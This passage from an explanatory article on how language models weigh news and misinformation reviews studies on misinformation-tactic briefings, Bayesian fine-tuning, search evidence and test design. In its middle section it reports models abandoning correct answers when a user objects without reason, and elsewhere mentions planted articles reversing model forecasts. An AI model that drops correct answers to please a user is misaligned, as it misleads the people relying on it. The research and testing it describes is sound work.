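Other features of the experiment may have helped the briefing. The models had to name the tactics they noticed before giving a rating, an extra step of analysis that the other briefings didn't include. A model had written every false claim, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so style could have helped the models spot the false ones. The models were also playing simulated American adults, and a rating given in character may differ from what the model would tell a user.

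Both models are old (GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in October 2023, three years before the paper came out), so current models may gain less from a briefing or not need one. A briefing on tactics also can't help a model spot a hoax that uses none of them. For example, "Daniel Osei won Tuesday's election with 54% of the vote" contains no fear, conspiracy or emotional language, even if it is false.

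The results for people were much weaker. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 American adults to the same briefings and asked each to rate 20 of the claims. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened the average gap by 0.23 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics (margin of error from 0.03 to 0.80) and close to zero on familiar ones. People reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected those reports.

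Average belief in true claims was almost the same in every group, at 5.08 or 5.09, so the briefing avoided the main side effect of general warnings. About 85% of people finished the longer briefings on tactics, compared with 92% for the others, so those who finished the longer ones may have been more motivated.

Guo and colleagues also gave the tactics to a model that was writing misinformation, which raised the average believability of its claims, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, from 2.68 to 2.94. When the judge was also given the tactics, the average fell to about 2.36, below the original score. Because the test contained only false claims, it measures disbelief rather than discernment, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

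### Room to reason

Developers can choose how long a model thinks before answering, which gives models an advantage over human readers. In Lee's experiments with reply length, a user objected to a model's answer without giving a reason. The results can be analysed with signal detection theory by counting a corrected mistake as a hit and an abandoned right answer as a false alarm. On general exam questions, Qwen3-4B's d′ rose from about 0.2 with replies of up to 96 tokens to 0.9 with replies of up to 1,024.

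The effect was even clearer on a set of school science questions. The model abandoned 3.6% of its right answers with both long and short replies, but it corrected 50% of its wrong answers with long replies and only 21% with short ones. Long replies therefore made the model better at deciding when to change its answer, whereas steering its activations against yielding had mostly made it change less often. Telling the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect in the short-reply test.

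Reasoning doesn't remove the problem completely. Even with long replies on the exam questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. OLMo-2, another small model, may have lost a little accuracy on the science questions when challenged, although the loss was within the margin of error.

A model most needs the ability to detect its own mistakes. Lee tested how much this ability would help by steering Qwen3-4B to keep its answer only when a predictor predicted that the answer was right. The predictor scored right answers higher than wrong ones about 81% of the time, but steering with it raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, while a perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9 points. The model had to answer without reasoning in these tests, so a model allowed to reason might have less to gain.

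A model can't work out what happened after its training cutoff, no matter how much it reasons. At best, it can infer that its information is old and that, for example, a city's mayor may have changed.

### Training on what the evidence supports

Another remedy is to train a model to give the probability that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would assign to a claim. Developers usually train on correct answers, which can penalise a model for reasonably believing a careful newspaper that made a rare mistake. The Bayesian probability avoids this because it depends only on the evidence the model has seen.

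Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* *Allow*, studied models trained in a similar way. The task was to recommend flights to a user whose preferences were hidden:

1. The model sees three flights that differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and recommends one.
2. The user reveals which flight they actually prefer.
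3. This repeats for five rounds, so the model can gradually work out what matters to the user.

One copy of Gemma-2 9B learned from the flights the user chose. A second copy learned from the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, including those that turned out wrong. On new examples, the second copy agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the first copy and about a third for guessing.

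That comparison favours the copy trained to imitate the program, since it measures agreement with the program rather than the user. Other results are more informative. When the Bayesian copy disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice only 17%, so even its mistakes were fairly sensible. The other copy gave them 48% and 26%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activations and fed them into an exact calculation of the best flight. This raised agreement with the program by only 2 points for the Bayesian copy but by 9 for the copy trained on real choices, which apparently held useful information about the user that it didn't fully use. When the researchers altered these beliefs, the Bayesian copy's recommendations usually changed as they should, while the other copy's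 hardly followed them.

Applying this to news would be much harder. In the flight task, the researchers can list every possible set of preferences and the user normally chooses the flight that suits them best, so a program can calculate the right probability. For news, a developer would have to estimate the starting probabilities and the reliability of each source. Training on bad estimates would teach the model to be consistently wrong.

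Developers could get around this by training a model on invented towns and newspapers whose reliability they have set in advance. The model could learn to estimate a source's reliability from the source's record and adjust its beliefs accordingly. Whether that skill would carry over to real newspapers is unknown, because Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only flight recommendations, using small models from 2024.

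### Looking a claim up

The most direct way for a model to check an event after its training cutoff is to search, as Claude did to confirm Maduro's capture. But ChatGPT's failure to search shows that having a search tool isn't enough, because a model first has to recognise that its memory may be stale.

A search also has to find independent evidence. In the earlier example, one article raised the probability that Lindqvist has a successor from 5% to 70%. A second article of the same quality, from a reporter who checked the result separately, would raise it to 99%. If the second article was copied from the first, the probability should stay at 70%, no matter how many other websites copied it. A model that counts every page as separate evidence would be easy to fool, since anyone can publish the same hoax on ten sites.

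Finding nothing can also be informative, but how informative depends on the event. Suppose the model gives a story a 70% chance of being true after reading the first article, and a search then finds no other report. For a small-town election, the chance of finding another report might be 60% if the story is true and 5% if it is false, so the empty search lowers the probability to about 50%. For the capture of a president, the chance might be 99% if the story is true and still 5% if it is false, so the empty search lowers the probability to about 2%. This assumes that the search tool works and covers recent news. If its index is a week old, an empty result is very weak evidence about yesterday's events.

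The model also still has to judge what it finds, because in Zhang and Stadie's experiment a single invented article reversed most of the forecasts it contradicted.

### A fair test

To find out whether a remedy improves discernment or only changes the criterion, a tester has to cross right and wrong beliefs with right and wrong sources. Several of the studies so far have done part of this, but recent events need particular care. The test could work as follows:

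1. **Choose the facts.** Include facts that don't change, facts that changed before the training cutoff, and facts that could have changed after it. In the last group, include both elections that brought in a new mayor and elections that the old mayor won. Otherwise a model could score perfectly by accepting every report of change.
2. **Measure the model's belief.** Ask each question several times without documents, then separate firm beliefs, which are harder to correct, from guesses.
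3. **Write matching reports.** For each question, have the same writer produce a true report and a false one of similar length and style. This prevents the model from passing by recognising text that another model wrote.
4. **Vary the source.** Present the same content as a user's claim, a retrieved document and the result of the model's own search. Include bare objections with no evidence, and a neutral request to answer again, which shows how often the model changes its answer by chance.
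5. **Let the model work normally.** Allow full reasoning, and run the test with and without search. Searching should return real pages as well as planted ones.

If matched true and false reports of an event after the cutoff differ only in the winner's name, even a perfect reasoner can't tell which is true. The sources therefore have to differ in reliability, and the model needs evidence of this, such as a record of how often each source has been right. No source should always be right or always be wrong.

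For these questions, the tester should score the probability the model states instead of just its final answer. Suppose the test uses two-candidate elections, each side wins half of them, and the model knows this. After one report, the probability that the reported winner really won should equal the source's accuracy. Three imaginary models might give these probabilities:

| Source | How often it is right | Gullible model | Doubting model | Discerning model |
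|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official results page | 99% | 97% | 60% | 98% |
| Local newspaper | 95% | 97% | 60% | 94% |
| Anonymous post | 60% | 97% | 60% | 62% |

The doubting model is right to doubt the anonymous post, but it doubts the official results far too much. A test that used only anonymous posts would overrate this model, and one that used only official results would overrate the gullible model.

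The tester should then report how often the model accepted false reports and how often it rejected true ones, separately for facts before and after the cutoff. An average could hide that a model separates true from false reports well for older facts but rejects most news from after the cutoff. Sensitivity and criterion are useful additions to the two error rates but can't replace them, because a developer also needs to know how many true reports users would lose.

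To judge a particular kind of training, a tester needs two copies of a model that differ only in that training, and enough questions to detect a modest drop in how often the model accepts true corrections. If one copy accepts 80% of them and the other 75%, giving each copy its own set of about 1,100 questions would provide an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both copies the same questions would usually reduce the number needed. With only 100 questions per copy, the tester would probably miss the drop and might report that the training had done no harm.
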